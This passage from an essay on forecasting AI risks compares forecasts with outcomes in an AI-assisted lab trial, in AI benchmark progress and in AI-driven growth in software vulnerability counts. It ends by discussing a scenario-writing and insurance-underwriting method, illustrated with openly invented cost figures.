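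| Group | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The groups were about equal in size, so these results correspond to about five people and four. Numbers this small can't rule out a modest benefit from the models, but the forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 people. Virologists expected 40% of the novices with language models to succeed, while superforecasters expected 16%. The virologists may have underestimated how hard their skills are to learn, though there were only 17 of them.

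A model can answer difficult questions about an experiment without enabling a beginner to carry it out. The trial is weaker evidence about late 2026, because developers have since released much stronger models. Forecasters should still give separate estimates for passing a test, helping a real person and causing an epidemic.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Most dated forecasts about AI concern its abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

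| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
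| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd's forecasts fell between that trend and the slower one before it. Todd also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can make success seem further away than it is.

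Forecasters did better over a single year in a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts for two tests of AI research and software engineering were also good or fairly close. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A safety team relying on the survey would have been least prepared for hacking, the ability that mattered most to it, but one test isn't enough to conclude that forecasters are generally worse at predicting dangerous abilities.

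Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Superforecasters were the most accurate group in the laboratory trial and among the least accurate on AI progress. A habit of expecting slow change could explain both results. If so, forecasters should probably predict earlier dates for new abilities but stay cautious about how quickly those abilities will lead to harm.

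### Software flaws in 2026

Computer security is one of the few fields where people can count both hazards and attacks. Security organisations record newly discovered software flaws and keep separate lists of those that attackers have used. Any recorded flaw is a hazard because it could let someone break in, and one that attackers have used is closer to harm, although the attack may have failed or affected only one company.

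Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. A different count found 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

A steady share can sound reassuring, but it is a share of a larger total:

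- 2025: 1.4% of 48,150 ≈ 670 exploited flaws
- 2026, up to mid-November: 1.4% of 100,222 ≈ 1,400 exploited flaws

On these figures, defenders face about twice as many flaws that attackers exploit, and have to find them among twice as many that attackers ignore. The number of exploited flaws would have stayed the same only if the share of flaws exploited had halved, to about 0.7%.

Other counts also show an increase, but its size varies. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes an analysis by Cisco's security researchers, which found that published flaws rose by 105% in a year. Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%, so the exploited share fell by about a third. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures that show exploitation growing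 by almost 100%.

The share of recorded software flaws that have been attacked is a questionable measure, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws, never calculates it. More organisations can now register flaws, so the number of records can grow even if software and attackers stay the same. Recent flaws have also had less time to be attacked.

Finding a flaw can also prevent harm, because the developer can fix it. Hinton reports that Microsoft released 1,415 security advisories in October, up from about 100 a month before June, and that attackers had already exploited only one of the flaws. In Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, a VulnCheck researcher says that AI has so far helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

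Brundage and colleagues correctly expected tools for finding flaws to help both attackers and defenders. A forecaster who predicted in 2025 that AI would double the number of recorded flaws would also have been right. These figures don't show whether the damage doubled too.

### Writing the story before the probability

All these forecasters had to think of an event before they could estimate its chance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving those two tasks to different people. One team writes detailed stories of possible disasters, and insurance underwriters then estimate each story's probability and cost. Decision-makers use the combined results, and the process repeats.

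The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the government described a bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specified details as fine as the wind speed, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. No such attack had happened, but the description was detailed enough for an insurer to work out which of its customers would be affected.

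Carpenter and colleagues sort disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events counts only the first kind. People can move events from the third kind to the second by writing stories, and an underwriter can then price them.

Suppose a city plans a welfare model like Amsterdam's. Records from elsewhere suggest one type of failure, and a team of writers adds two more. All the figures are invented.

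| Story | Chance per year | Cost if it happens | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags delay payments to hundreds of people, as has happened elsewhere | 20% | €2 million | €400,000 |
| A software update stops every payment on the first of the month | 5% | €4 million | €200,000 |
| Someone steals and publishes all the applicants' bank records | 2% | €30 million | €600,000 |
| Total | | | €1,200,000 |

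Past cases alone would give €400,000, a third of the total. Detail can also lower an estimate. If the writers mention that the city deletes bank records after 30 days, the underwriters might cut their estimate of the theft's cost to €5 million. Its expected cost would then be €100,000 a year, and the total would fall to €700,000. Disasters nobody has imagined add nothing to the total, so it may still be too low.

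A weakness of the method is that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, but often more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent. That should help, since the underwriters have no stake in the story, but they might still find it persuasive.

Underwriters may also have very little basis for estimating a probability. When Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a major outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. An average of such forecasts can look far more precise than it is.

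Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, their process gives better estimates than past events alone. Researchers could test whether it works for real teams by adding it to the trial with frozen proposals. Some teams would write stories and pass them to separate underwriters, others would give their own probabilities directly, and a third group would use only records of past incidents. Researchers could compare the three groups on coverage, false alarms and the accuracy of their probabilities.

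Such a trial could not test the probabilities of real catastrophes. Among 1,000 projects, researchers would expect about 20 cases of a particular failure in a year if each project had a 2% chance of it, and about ten if the chance was 1%. With only 50 projects, the expected numbers would be 1 and 0.5, which are too close to tell apart. The trial would have to use more common events, such as an upheld complaint or a suspended system, and researchers would have to assume that teams who forecast those well also forecast disasters well.

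AI could make the underwriting cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But Alexander says they still have trouble with conditional questions, meaning questions about how one event would change the chance of another. A city deciding on a proposal needs answers to such questions, because it wants to know how likely each harm is if the project goes ahead and if it is cancelled.
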